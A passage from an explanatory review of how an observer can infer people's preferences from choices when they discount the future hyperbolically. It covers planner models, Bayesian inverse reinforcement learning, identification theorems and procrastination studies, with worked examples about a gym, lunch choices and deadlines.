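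Demand for commitment is a further argument that measured hyperbolic discounting is a preference. In a study by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, 28% of people gave present-biased answers to hypothetical questions, and those people were more likely to open a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Gabaix and Laibson's patient person would have no use for such an account. Enke and colleagues cite evidence that confusion can also make people appear to want commitment, but confusion alone would not explain why present-biased people were more likely to want it.

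### What an observer should infer

An observer who ignores discounting will underestimate how much a person values distant rewards, such as the smoker's later health. The observer can correct this mistake by accounting for the low weight the person gives those rewards, whatever the reason for it, but what the person does next depends on that reason.

| Source of the curve | After planning to wait for the $110, the person on day 30 | What could change the choice |
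|---|---|---|
| Taste for immediate rewards | Takes the $100 | Removing the $100 in advance |
| Constant risk of unknown size | Waits | A guarantee of payment |
| Blurred view of the future | Takes the $100 more often than not | A clearer idea of the later reward |
| Errors in combining amounts and delays | Has no new reason to switch | Help with the calculation |

If the curve reflects a preference, the observer can put it into the planner model as a fixed discount function, as Skalse and Abate do. If it reflects a belief about risk, the planner model needs a probability that changes with experience. In that case, a fixed function would wrongly predict that the person gives in on day 30 and is just as impatient with someone they trust completely.

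If the hyperbolic curve comes from a blurred view of the future, more data of the same kind will not reveal this. Gabaix and Laibson prove that an analyst who fits a standard model of noisy choice to the patient person in their model will recover the discount function 1/(1 + αt) exactly and predict every choice probability correctly. The analyst will still be wrong about what the person wants, and the predictions will fail once the person gets better information. Boltzmann noise can't account for the error either, because it leaves each option's average value unchanged, whereas a blurred view moves the values of distant rewards towards what is typical.

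When measured present bias comes from error, Enke and colleagues recommend reducing the error instead of treating it as a preference that policy should respect. Whether policy should respect a real present bias is a separate question. An observer could also use their tasks without delay, asking the same person to value shrunken payments that involve no wait, to see how much of the apparent present bias remains. If the estimate of β is 0.85 both with and without a delay, it gives no reason to think that the person cares less about the future.

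## Bayesian inference with planners written as programs

An observer who doesn't know why a person took the sooner reward can start with several explanations and use the person's choices to judge between them. In the inference method built by Evans and colleagues, the observer considers a large set of possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how strongly they discount the future and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. The observer calculates how probable the recorded actions would be for each possible person, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each.

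This calculation needs a planner model that a computer can run. Evans and his co-authors wrote theirs in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. A program in such a language makes random choices, and the language has built-in methods for working out which settings probably produced a given result. A researcher can therefore change the planner without inventing a new inference method.

### Two functions and a counter

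The planner consists of two functions that call each other. The first gives the probability of each action, and the second gives an action's value. An action's value depends on what the person will do next, so the second function calls the first, which calls the second for the next step, and so on until the episode ends.

```
choose(state, d):
    for each action a:
        weight[a] = exp(α × value(state, a, d))
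    return each weight divided by their sum

value(state, a, d):
    v = utility(state, a) / (1 + k × d)
    if the episode ends here: return v
    next = the state that follows
    if naive:          p = choose(next, d + 1)
    if sophisticated:  p = choose(next, 0)
    return v + sum over a' of p[a'] × value(next, a', d + 1)
```

The counter d is the number of steps between the present and the moment the person is imagining. It is 0 for every real choice. When k = 0, the counter has no effect, and the program describes a consistent planner.

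The naive and sophisticated planners differ only in the delay they use to predict the next choice. The naive planner uses d + 1, as if the later self will weigh the options by their distance from today, whereas the sophisticated planner uses 0, because the later self will weigh them by their distance from that moment. Both planners then value the result at delay d + 1, because the present self is deciding.

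Discounting shrinks the differences between distant options. As a side effect, a naive planner predicts that its later choices will be more random than they really will be. With k = 1 and α = 1, two options that differ in utility by 10 when they arrive differ by only 1 when they are nine steps away. The planner predicts that it will pick the better one 73% of the time, but it will actually pick it almost always.

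People can also be wrong about the world, so Evans and colleagues replace the state in the program with a probability for each possible state. The modeled person updates these probabilities after seeing, for example, that a shop is closed.

A person's utilities, initial beliefs, planner type, k and α then define a possible person. In the prior, these are independent, and every value within a fixed range is equally likely. Evans and colleagues divide the continuous quantities into a grid and calculate the probability of the observed actions at every grid point. This gives a joint posterior, which shows how a conclusion about one quantity depends on the others.

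### The gym membership as evidence

Suppose someone joins the gym in the earlier example and then goes home without exercising. The observer knows the fee and the effort, but not whether this person values the benefits of exercise at 30 or 0. The person may be consistent, naive or sophisticated, with k = 1 for the last two types. All six combinations of value and type are equally likely beforehand, and α = 1.

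| Planner | Benefits | Probability of joining | Probability that a member goes home | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 30 | 1.000 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 |
| Naive | 30 | 0.682 | 0.731 | 0.498 |
| Sophisticated | 30 | 0.387 | 0.731 | 0.283 |
| Consistent | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 |
| Naive | 0 | 0.268 | 1.000 | 0.268 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 |

In the second row, as in the earlier example, exercise is worth 2 to the naive planner before joining and −1 to a member. The naive planner expects to exercise with probability 0.88, so joining is worth −1 + 0.88 × 2 = 0.76 and they join with probability 0.68. Once they are a member, they go home with probability 0.73. The sophisticated planner knows that a member will exercise with probability only 0.27, so joining is worth −1 + 0.27 × 2 = −0.46 and they join with probability 0.39.

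The first three rows add up to 0.78 and the last three to 0.81, so the probability that the person values exercise is 0.78/1.59 = 0.49. If the same thing happens again and the person learns nothing from it, the observer squares each likelihood, and the probability rises to 0.60. After five such episodes it is 0.89. The naive explanation accounts for most of this increase, because each episode is 1.85 times as likely under it as under indifference to exercise, and 1.85⁵ is about 22. An observer who allowed only consistent planners would put the probability at about 3 in a million after a single episode.

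(Skalse and Abate's planners, which ignore their own future noise, give slightly different figures: 0.48, 0.60 and 0.91.)

The result also depends on which utilities the observer considers. Suppose the observer adds a seventh possibility, a consistent person who gets nothing from exercise but likes being a member, so that joining is worth +1. All seven possibilities are equally likely at the start. This new person joins with probability 0.73 and then almost certainly goes home. This possibility explains each episode better than naive planning does, so after five episodes the probability that the person values exercise is 0.13 instead of 0.89. Including biased planners in the prior makes it possible to infer the right values, but the observer still needs some reason to think a liking for memberships is improbable.

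### Donuts and a vegetarian café

Evans and colleagues illustrate their method with people walking to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the farther donut shop, and goes into the donut shop instead. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have done better to go to the nearer one. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the farther donut shop.

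In their model, each meal has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting when it is close and regrettable afterwards. Suppose a donut has a utility of 9 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the café has 0 on arrival and 12 a step later. These numbers, chosen here for illustration, produce both walks with k = 1 and no noise.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value when the second donut shop is one step away |
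|---|---|---|---|
| First donut shop | 3 | 9/4 − 6/5 = 1.05 | |
| Second donut shop | 4 | 9/5 − 6/6 = 0.80 | 9/2 − 6/3 = 2.50 |
| Café, short route | 6 | 12/8 = 1.50 | 12/5 = 2.40 |
| Café, long route | 8 | 12/10 = 1.20 | |

Alice is naive. She sets out for the café because it has the highest value at the start, 1.50, but gives in three steps later, when a donut is worth 2.50 to her and the café 2.40. Beth is sophisticated and has the same utilities. She knows that the short route would end at the second donut shop, which is worth only 0.80 to her at the start, so she takes the long route. If that route were closed, she would go straight to the first donut shop.

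An observer who knew everything except the later value of the café meal could infer its range from these walks. If Alice is naive, the café must be worth more than 8.4, or she would have gone to the first donut shop, and less than 12.5, or she would have walked past the second. If Beth is sophisticated, the range is 10.5 to 12.5, because above 12.5 she could have safely taken the short route. Evans and colleagues use the same form of inference. From Alice's walk, they conclude either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and values the café more than donuts, but not by too much. From Beth's, they conclude that the café's value and the strength of her discounting must be in balance.

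A mistaken belief can also explain Beth's walk. Suppose the noodle shop on her route is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the door locked and gone on to the café. The more likely it is that she thought the shop was open, the stronger the evidence that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, the observer can't learn from her walk whether she likes noodles.

In the third case, the same person has lunch three times, eating donuts twice and reaching the café once, by Beth's long route. Evans and colleagues find a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, even though counting visits would suggest a preference for donuts. The probability is higher if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. A sophisticated person who prefers the café may still eat donuts whenever there is no safe way around them, but someone who prefers donuts has no reason to make the detour.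 If the model leaves out time inconsistency, the inferred preference is for donuts. It then has to treat the detour as a random mistake, and this much randomness makes predictions of later lunches very uncertain.

### Whether people draw the same conclusions

Nobody knows the true preferences of an invented person, so Evans and colleagues compared their method with human judgment in three experiments.

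The first experiment had 120 subjects. They saw two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café, and learned that the person knew which shops were open. One group then saw Alice's walk and the other saw Beth's. Each subject rated four explanations from 1 to 3, all of them common answers in a pilot study. Temptation got the highest average rating for Alice, ahead of a wish for variety, a preference for donuts and the distance to the café. For Beth, the highest-rated explanation was avoiding temptation. Because subjects had already seen evidence of the preference, this experiment tests how people explain a departure from a known preference, not whether they can infer one.

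In the second experiment, subjects had no such background and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one explained Alice's walk, and 40 explained a version of Beth's in which the noodle shop was closed. The researchers sorted the explanations into categories that correspond to settings of the model, such as a probability above 0.85 that the noodle shop is open. They then calculated how likely the walk would be under each setting.

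For both walks, people and the model ranked the same three of the four explanations highest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random rankings of four items have the same top three a quarter of the time. It is more informative that both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. Evans and colleagues attribute the model's ranking to the narrow range of utilities that temptation requires. With the illustrative numbers above, temptation explains Beth's detour only if the café is worth between 10.5 and 12.5, while a wish for noodles explains her route over a much wider range.

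In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and were asked which place the person having lunch preferred. Of these, 27 (54%) chose the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59% and report a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 7 points. But with 50 subjects, 7 points is one standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%. The result is therefore compatible with both 59% and an even split.

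The two numbers also measure different things. If every subject had thought the café 59% likely and chosen the likelier answer, all of them would have said the café. The experiment shows that many people don't simply count visits, since otherwise nearly everyone would have said donuts, but it can't show that they reason as the model does.

Agreement with human judges would be limited evidence that the model is accurate, because people may make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues' priorities for later work include more realistic problems and a better standard than human judgment.

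### Procrastinators and people who never explore

Evans and Stuhlmüller later wrote an online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (agentmodels.org), with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. Readers can run and change its planners in a browser. Its main addition to the 2016 method is a limit on how many steps ahead a person plans. The observer infers this limit together with the person's utilities, beliefs and discounting.

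One chapter describes an observer who updates every day while someone puts off a task. Doing the work lowers the person's utility by 1, and each day of delay takes 0.1 off the eventual reward. The person waits eight times and does the work at the last opportunity. The observer's prior for the reward covers values from 0.5 to 8.

Just before that last opportunity, an observer who assumes consistent planning is almost sure that the reward is worth less than the work, and gives the person a 0.5% chance of working. An observer who also allows naive hyperbolic discounting puts the chance at about 20%. For example, on the first day, someone with k = 4 and a reward of 7 values working that day at −1 + 7/5 = 0.40 and working the next day at −1/5 + 6.9/9 = 0.57, so they wait. At the last opportunity, working is worth −1 + 6.2/5 = 0.24 and not working is worth nothing, so they work. The chance is no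 higher because the person may also be consistent and uninterested, or discount too steeply to work even at the last opportunity.

When the person finally does the work, the first observer has to revise its estimates abruptly, concluding that the reward was large and the person extremely erratic. The second observer raises its estimate of the reward and barely changes its estimate of the noise.

The method can recover less about a person who never finishes a task. In slides on their research, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper and then puts it off every day until the deadline. An observer who allows for discounting infers a somewhat higher value for helping the friend than one who doesn't, but both infer a low value because a record with no work in it contains little evidence that the person cared.

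The textbook also has an example about exploration. A person repeatedly chooses between two boxes. One always contains chocolate. The other has a 0.3 probability of containing champagne every time, and otherwise it is always empty. Champagne is worth 20. The observer sees the person take the chocolate on the first turn and wants to know how much they like chocolate.

Trying the second box has a lasting benefit, because a lucky person can have champagne on every later turn. With n turns and chocolate worth c, a person who plans to the end tries it if 0.3 × 20n + 0.7(n − 1)c is more than nc. If such a person refuses, c must be above 9.2 with two turns and above 16.2 with ten. But someone who thinks only about the current turn compares c with 0.3 × 20 = 6, however many turns remain. An observer who assumes full planning will therefore infer a stronger liking for chocolate the more turns there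 are, even though the person may not have looked ahead.

### What enumeration costs

These examples are small because the method tries every possibility. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a trillion possible 20-step walks. The programs avoid most of this work by storing each result and reusing it. A grid of 100 squares has at most 40,000 combinations of location, steps remaining and d, so planning for one possible person is quick.

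However, the observer has to repeat it for each possible person. Three restaurants with two utilities each, plus k and α, make eight unknown numbers. With ten values for each, there are 100 million possible people of each time-inconsistent type, and a fourth restaurant would multiply this by 100. Three values for each would reduce the number to 6,561, but a coarse grid can miss the right answer. For example, a grid of 0, 10 and 20 for the café's value would miss the range from 10.5 to 12.5 in which sophisticated planning explains Beth's detour.

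Planning takes even more computation when the person is uncertain about the world. With ten restaurants, the person may know that each one is open, know that it is closed, or not know, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states of knowledge at every location. According to the textbook, the time needed for exact planning under such uncertainty grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem, and people make systematic errors even in laboratory versions that a computer solves easily. An exact planner may therefore be both slow and a poor model of how people plan under uncertainty.

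Researchers have since tried to reduce what the observer has to assume or calculate. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, ask whether an algorithm could learn people's biases from data, so that nobody has to program them. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, still use programs, but they describe a person's preferences directly as probabilities and derive rewards from these, rather than starting with a reward function.

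The methods of Yao and colleagues and of Nofshin and colleagues, described earlier, keep the reward function and address narrower questions. GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, a June 2026 copy of the textbook's technical notes, lists WebPPL, one of the original tools, as no longer actively maintained, and the site runs on a version from 2019.

### Learning the discount function itself

Evans and colleagues assume a hyperbolic curve and infer its steepness along with the utilities. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat the rewards as known and infer the shape of the curve as well. Their discount function is

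S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a

where a and b are the unknowns. With a = 1 and b = 1/k, it is the ordinary hyperbolic weight. It comes from an extension of Sozou's argument about a constant risk of unknown size, with a more flexible prior for the risk. They require a to be above 1, because under ordinary hyperbolic discounting a steady reward that continues for ever would have infinite value.

As time passes, their planner revises its estimate of the risk, so at time t it weights a reward at a later time τ by S(τ)/S(t). Schultheis and colleagues describe the resulting changes in behaviour as preference reversals. However, the planner keeps to its plans, as Sozou's person does, and any switch from spending to investing would have been predictable from the beginning. The method is therefore unsuitable for the smoker who keeps breaking a resolution.

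The method infers a and b from the moments when a person switches from one action to another. Both actions must have the same value at that moment, so the method looks for the a and b that bring their values as close together as possible at every observed switch. A neural network approximates the value of each situation at each time.

A simplified version of one of their tasks shows how this works. At every moment, a person can spend a unit of income for an immediate reward of 1, or invest it and receive a reward of r per period for as long as the account survives. At time t, that stream is worth r(b + t)/(a − 1). The person spends at first and begins to invest when the stream is worth 1, at

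t = (a − 1)/r − b

If r = 0.1 and the switch comes at t = 5, then a = 2 and b = 5 fit, but so do a = 3 and b = 15. A second observation at a different interest rate distinguishes the two pairs. With r = 0.05, the switch would come at t = 15 under the first pair and at t = 25 under the second.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a person divides income between spending and saving while the interest rate varies at random. In the other, a person moves a point along a line towards either a small reward nearby or a large one far away. The researchers generated switching times from known values of a and b, added noise, and calculated how well a grid of other values fitted. The fit was best near the true values, and the calculated direction of improvement mostly pointed towards them. This suggests a search would find roughly the right values, at least when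 the observer knows exactly how the task works and when each switch happened. They left experiments with people to later work.

The method also depends on knowing the rewards. Suppose the observer in the simplified task doesn't know how much the person enjoys income from interest compared with income they earn and spend at once. Someone with a = 3 who enjoys interest income twice as much will switch at the same time as someone with a = 2 and the same b, whatever the interest rate, so the observer couldn't tell them apart however many switches they saw in this task.

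## What choices alone cannot reveal

The observer's difficulty with interest income is a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would fit more than one reward function or set of parameters.

With unlimited data, an observer would know the exact probability of every action in every state. Under Boltzmann choice, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals α times the difference in their values. If a gym member exercises with probability 27% and goes home with probability 73%, then at α = 1 exercising is worth 1 less to them than going home. But the probabilities would be the same if both actions were worth 100 more. Choices reveal how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state is. (They don't reveal the scale either, unless the observer knows α, because doubling every reward and halving α changes nothing.)

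### What remains open when the planner is known

Skalse and Abate work out what this means for naive and sophisticated planners. Let Q(s, a) be the value that a naive planner places on action a in state s. Two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if their values satisfy

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action, where the potential Φ(s) is a number that depends only on the state. Sophisticated potential shaping has the same definition, but with the sophisticated planner's values. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann choices if and only if they differ in this way. They also prove that every choice of Φ produces such a reward function. One finds it by adjusting the rewards in the last states first and then working backwards.

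In the gym example, suppose the observer knows that the person is naive, with k = 1 and α = 1. The state in which the person enjoys the benefits of exercise offers only one action, so the observer learns nothing from choices there and can lower the reward for the benefits from 30 to 0. Exercising must still be worth −1 to a member, so its own reward has to rise from −16 to −1. Under the original rewards, the person valued the member's best plan at 2 before joining. The best plan is now to go home, which is worth 0, so the reward for joining has to rise from −1 to +1.

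| | Joining | Exercising | Benefits | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −1 | −16 | 30 | Join and exercise |
| Same choices if the person is naive | +1 | −1 | 0 | Join and go home |
| Same choices if the person is sophisticated | −1 | −1 | 0 | Go home without joining |

An observer who assumes consistent planning might wrongly infer the liking for memberships in the second row, and an observer with the correct planner model can't rule it out either. The third row shows a different alternative for the sophisticated planner. It doesn't need to change the reward for joining, because this planner expected to go home anyway.

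Outside knowledge can settle the question. Suppose the observer also knows that joining has a reward of −1. Let e be the reward of exercise and b the reward of its benefits. The observer can infer that e + b/2 = −1 from the member's choices and that e/2 + b/3 = 2 from the decision to join, so e = −16 and b = 30. This works because the naive person changes their mind. For an exponential discounter with γ = 1/2, the plan is worth e + b/2 to a member and half as much before joining, so the second observation would add no information. It would also add none for the sophisticated planner, whose decision to join doesn't depend on e or b as long as they expect to go home.

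Under exponential discounting, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Skalse and Abate note that other discount functions have no comparable formula, and that the family of equivalent rewards depends on which states follow which actions. Two reward functions that lead to the same choices in one environment may therefore lead to different choices in another.

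### Using the rewards with another discount function

This ambiguity does not affect predictions of what the same person will do in the same environment, since every reward function in the family gives the same prediction. It matters when the observer wants to know what the person would do without their impatience, for example to advise them, because each of the three reward functions in the table leads to different advice.

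Skalse and Abate's Theorem 8 shows that this problem is general. Suppose the observed person uses one discount function and the observer wants to predict behaviour under another. Both planners can be resolute, naive or sophisticated, with any amount of noise. Unless the two functions agree at every delay possible with the given number of states, there is an environment where every reward function has an alternative that leads to the same observed choices but different choices under the second discount function. If the second planner discounts exponentially and the two functions differ, some such alternative also makes a different policy optimal.

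The proof uses a choice between a reward now and a reward after t steps. Adding x to the first and x/d(t) to the second doesn't change how a person with discount function d chooses. For example, a person with k = 1 gives a reward three steps away a weight of 1/4. If they can have 2 now or 4 in three steps, they value the options at 2 and 1, so they take the immediate reward with probability 73%. The probability is the same if the rewards are 1 now and 0 later. But someone with γ = 0.9 should wait in the first case, because 4 × 0.9³ is 2.9, and take the immediate reward in the second.

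Theorem 8 shows only that at least one environment has this problem. Theorem 9 covers almost all environments, but requires the two discount functions to differ at a delay of one step. It also requires the environment to have at least one controllable state, meaning a non-terminal state that a person can make more or less likely to come next by choosing a different action. Gym membership is one. The observer can add x to the reward for joining and subtract 2x from the reward for whatever the member does next. Someone with k = 1 gives that next step half weight, so the changes cancel when they decide whether to join. Their choices as a member don't change either, because both options lose the same amount. But for a person who doesn't discount, joining is now worth x less.

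Both theorems show that a misleading alternative exists, but not that an observer is likely to choose it. In the gym example, the observer can assume lower benefits and adjust the other two rewards to match. Without discounting, the best plan is still to join and exercise unless the assumed benefits are below 2, and their true value is 30. An observer with even a rough idea of what fitness is worth would therefore give the right advice.

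The proofs apply only to environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Tossing a coin until it lands heads doesn't qualify because, although it almost certainly ends, no fixed number of tosses is sure to be enough. Without some such limit, a plan's value may be infinite under hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate also do not determine exactly which rewards fit a resolute planner, whose values depend on the date as well as the state.

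All these results assume the observer knows the planner model. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that if the observer has to infer the model too, even a preference for simpler explanations won't generally separate a person's values from their mistakes.

### Situations that differ only in the future

Economists reached similar conclusions in the study of dynamic discrete choice, which infers preferences from sequences of decisions such as when to replace a machine. In their August 2026 review, Rawat and Rust describe identification as a problem this field shares with IRL. The problem matters to economists because they often want to predict the effects of untried policies. One study in the review inferred Danish drivers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars and used them to predict what would happen under lower taxes.

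The standard economic model gives the same choice probabilities as Boltzmann choice but explains the randomness differently. In this model, the person always picks the best option given passing circumstances that the analyst can't see, which makes having a choice more valuable. If two options are each worth 1 on average and α = 1, a person who can pick whichever suits them better that day gets log(e + e) ≈ 1.69 on average. The randomness in Skalse and Abate's planners brings no such benefit.

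In the 1990s, John Rust showed that choices alone do not determine the discount factor in these models. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar extended the analysis in 2002. An analyst who already knows the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen circumstances, and the payoff of one action in each state can infer the other payoffs from the choices. To infer the discount factor as well, the analyst needs a further assumption.

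One such assumption, called an exclusion restriction, is that something affects the future consequences of an action but not its immediate payoff. Suppose a check-up has an unknown immediate payoff u and a later benefit, weighted by d, of 10 for one group and 20 for another. The alternative is worth 0 to everyone. From the choice probabilities, the analyst calculates that the check-up is worth −1 to the first group and 5 to the second. If u is the same for both groups, then 10d = 6, so d = 0.6 and u = −7. If u can differ between them, every value of d fits.

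The restriction has to be true, but choices alone cannot prove that it is. For example, a family history of a disease might violate the restriction by making the appointment for a check-up more frightening as well as raising its later benefit.

Even a true restriction may leave several possible values for the discount factor γ. Suppose an action has the same immediate payoff in two situations, but in the second it brings 10 more after one step and 10 less after two. If the analyst finds that the action is worth 1.6 more in the second situation, then 10γ − 10γ² = 1.6, which is true for both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8.

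Measuring present bias requires more comparisons. In the check-up example, the weight of 0.6 is βδ, which could mean a β of 0.6 with a δ of 1 or a β of 0.67 with a δ of 0.9. If a similar comparison gave a weight of 0.54 on benefits two steps away, δ would be 0.54/0.6 = 0.9. In practice, the analyst rarely knows the later benefits and has to infer them from later choices, which also depend on β. A partially naive person's forecasts of those choices depend on β̂ as well.

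Hanming Fang and Yang Wang claimed in 2015 that exclusion restrictions generically identify β, β̂ and δ, and applied their method to women's decisions about mammograms. "Generically" usually means in all but exceptional cases. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord objected that Fang and Wang's definition of the word was too weak. A model could satisfy it even if no data could determine its parameters, so the claim did not show that the parameters are identified. Abbring and Daljord also found errors in the proof.

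Abbring, Daljord and Fedor Iskhakov then studied sophisticated planners. They reduced the problem to polynomial equations in β and δ, like the one for γ above but with more unknowns, and used these to limit the number of possible answers. They concluded that the data usually determine both parameters in principle, but that precise estimates are difficult because exclusion restrictions do not capture preference reversals well.

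Aprajit Mahajan, Christian Michel and Alessandro Tarozzi combined data on purchases of insecticide-treated bed nets in rural India with data on what households believed about malaria and whether they chose contracts that committed them to having the nets re-treated. They used these data to estimate households' preferences and how many households were consistent, naive or sophisticated. Their results depend on the model, but choices about commitment contracts provide evidence that ordinary purchases don't. Choices between menus provide similar evidence.

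### When people finish a task

Leaving a task until the deadline looks like a clear sign of present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, ask what an analyst can learn from completion dates alone. They assume that each day's payoff from doing the task is drawn independently from the same distribution. The analyst knows that the person uses the β and δ weights, and knows the exact probability that someone who hasn't finished yet will finish on each day, but doesn't know the distribution of payoffs.

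A consistent person may also wait, hoping the task will take less effort on another day. Suppose someone has to do a task today or tomorrow, and on each day it is equally likely to take 3 or 7 units of effort. A consistent person expects it to take 5 units tomorrow, so they do it today if it takes 3. A person with β = 1/2 would always wait, because they count tomorrow's expected effort as only 2.5. But if the task were equally likely to take 1 or 7 units, they would count tomorrow's expected effort as 2 and do the task today whenever it took 1. They would then do half of their tasks on the first day, just as the consistent person does when tasks take 3 or 7 units.

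Heidhues and Strack prove that such a match is always possible for sophisticated people. For any β and δ, and any series of completion probabilities between 0 and 1 that never falls as the deadline approaches, some distribution of payoffs produces exactly that series. The same is true of fully naive people if δ is below 1 and there is a penalty for not finishing. They expect the result to hold for partially naive people too, but their method of proof doesn't cover that case.

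They also prove that the completion probability never falls in this model, whatever the person's β, β̂ and δ. A fall would therefore be evidence against the model, but not for or against present bias. The test requires data on individuals. If some people always finish on the first of three days and the rest always finish on the third, the rate for the whole group falls to zero on the second day even though nobody's own probability falls.

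In one of their examples, a person has ten days to pay a parking fine, missing the deadline costs an extra $5, and δ = 1. For one person, β = 1 and the median daily cost of dealing with the fine is $2.72. Another is sophisticated, with β = 0.7, a median daily cost of only $1 and a wider spread of costs. According to Heidhues and Strack, the two people's probabilities of paying differ by less than 1% in every period. An analyst would need a great deal of data to tell them apart, even knowing that both cost distributions are log-normal (the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve).

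Assuming the wrong kind of distribution can make a consistent person look strongly biased. In a second example, a consistent person must do a task within five days, and each day's payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. On the fourth day, waiting is worth 0 on average, so the person acts half the time. On the third day, waiting is worth 0.25, because the person can act on the fourth day if that day's payoff is above 0. Working backwards gives completion probabilities of 26%, 30%, 37.5%, 50% and 100% for days one to five.

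Suppose an analyst knows these probabilities exactly, as well as δ and the mean and variance of the payoffs, but assumes a normal distribution. The best estimate of β is then 0.82, although the true value is 1. Assuming a logistic distribution gives about 0.76, and an extreme value distribution about 0.57. The normal distribution fits so well that the analyst would have little reason to suspect it was wrong.

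### What additional data can show

An analyst could learn more by asking people each day how much they would pay to keep the task open, or to have someone else do it. If a time-consistent person often waits, the payoffs must vary a lot, which makes the chance of a better day valuable. That value falls quickly near the deadline, as fewer days remain. A present-biased person may wait mainly to put off the effort, so the value they place on waiting falls more slowly.

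Heidhues and Strack show how to calculate which values of β and δ fit such data without assuming a particular distribution, but narrowing the range takes many observations. For the consistent person in the five-day example, an analyst who knows δ is 1 can narrow β only to between 0.82 and 1.28. With twenty days, that range becomes very small, but a β of 0.84 still fits if the analyst doesn't know δ.

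Willingness to pay for worse payoffs would be more direct evidence, because someone who believed they were consistent would never want them. Suppose a sophisticated person with β = 1/8 and δ = 1 has three days to do a task that, each day, pays 12 with probability 3/4 and 2 otherwise. On the second day, they would accept even the 2, because the third day's average of 9.5 counts as only 1.2. A tax of 1 on finishing reduces the payoffs to 11 and 1. They would then turn down the 1, because the third day's average of 8.5 counts as 1.06. If they wait on the first day, they can therefore expect 10.4 after tax, compared with 9.5 without it, so they prefer the tax. These figures are from one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, multiplied by eight.

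In their model, however, nobody wants an earlier deadline, because the task never becomes harder with time. An analyst therefore can't treat the absence of such deadlines as evidence that people have no present bias. Most of Ariely and Wertenbroch's students did set themselves early deadlines, so if they had present bias of the β and δ kind, they must have expected conditions to change. For example, suppose a task takes 0.9 units of effort today, 1 tomorrow and 1.5 the day after. A sophisticated person with β = 1/2 who waits today knows they will wait again tomorrow, so they would like a deadline of tomorrow.

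Like Yao and colleagues, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, 2026) combine data from several people who share the same rewards. They assume, however, that the analyst knows a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. Adding a person can shrink the set of rewards that fit the data, never enlarge it. But a reward function that values everything equally always remains in the set, because it makes all behaviour equally good. The limits are also hard to set for people whose present bias is unknown, because how far they fall short depends on the rewards the analyst is trying to infer.

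### Why students left their work late

Real records of late work also have several plausible explanations. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, analysed data on 173 psychology students who had to take part in seven hours of experiments during a 16-week semester and could do extra hours for a higher grade. They sorted the students' progress into eight patterns, including early completion, steady work, two bursts with a gap between them, and a rush at the end. Chebolu and Dayan then simulated three reasons for delay.

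The first is ordinary exponential discounting. If students feel the reward only when grades arrive at the end of the semester, a student with a γ of 0.9 per week does best to enjoy other activities first and work late, without any change of mind. If the reward comes as soon as they complete the seven hours, the same student starts early. An observer therefore has to know when the student feels rewarded, and the students' comments suggested that the timing varied.

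The second reason is that a student discounts effort more steeply than rewards. Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort and brings an immediate reward of 12, with weekly discount factors of 0.5 for effort and 0.9 for rewards. Doing the task now is worth 2, while doing it in three weeks seems to be worth 12 × 0.9³ − 10 × 0.5³ = 7.5, more than at any other time. Three weeks later the calculation is the same, so the student keeps postponing the task until the deadline gets close. A student who applied either discount factor to both effort and rewards would plan consistently.

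The third reason is that a student waits for a more interesting experiment. In this simulation, an interesting one has a 5% chance of appearing each week. A student who doesn't discount at all waits for one, and may end up doing most of the work near the deadline. A student with γ = 0.9 takes whatever is available and finishes sooner. An observer who treats lateness as a sign of impatience would wrongly conclude that the first student is less patient than the second.

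Any of the three explanations can account for a rush at the end. Beliefs and abilities also affect the timing. A student who underestimates how quickly they work will start earlier than they need to, and one who finds long sessions especially tiring will spread the work out. Chebolu and Dayan compared the simulated patterns with the real ones by eye and didn't fit the models to individual students. Their results show that each explanation is possible, but not how common each one is.

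They suggest changing the task to separate the explanations. Giving the reward immediately on completion would remove the delay caused by ordinary discounting of a distant reward. Making every experiment equally dull would remove any reason to wait for a better one. If students still delayed, the experimenter could increase the reward. In the simulations, a large enough reward ends the delay caused by discounting effort more steeply, so any remaining delay would need another explanation.

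## What goes wrong when the assumed planner is wrong

An observer who assumes the wrong planner model can explain every choice they have seen and still be badly wrong about the next one. For example, the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow. An observer who assumes exponential discounting can explain this preference only with a γ below 100/110, or about 0.91 per day. Over a year, that compounds to a weight of less than 10⁻¹⁵, whereas the person gives an outcome a year away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2 × 365) = 1/74, or about 0.0135.

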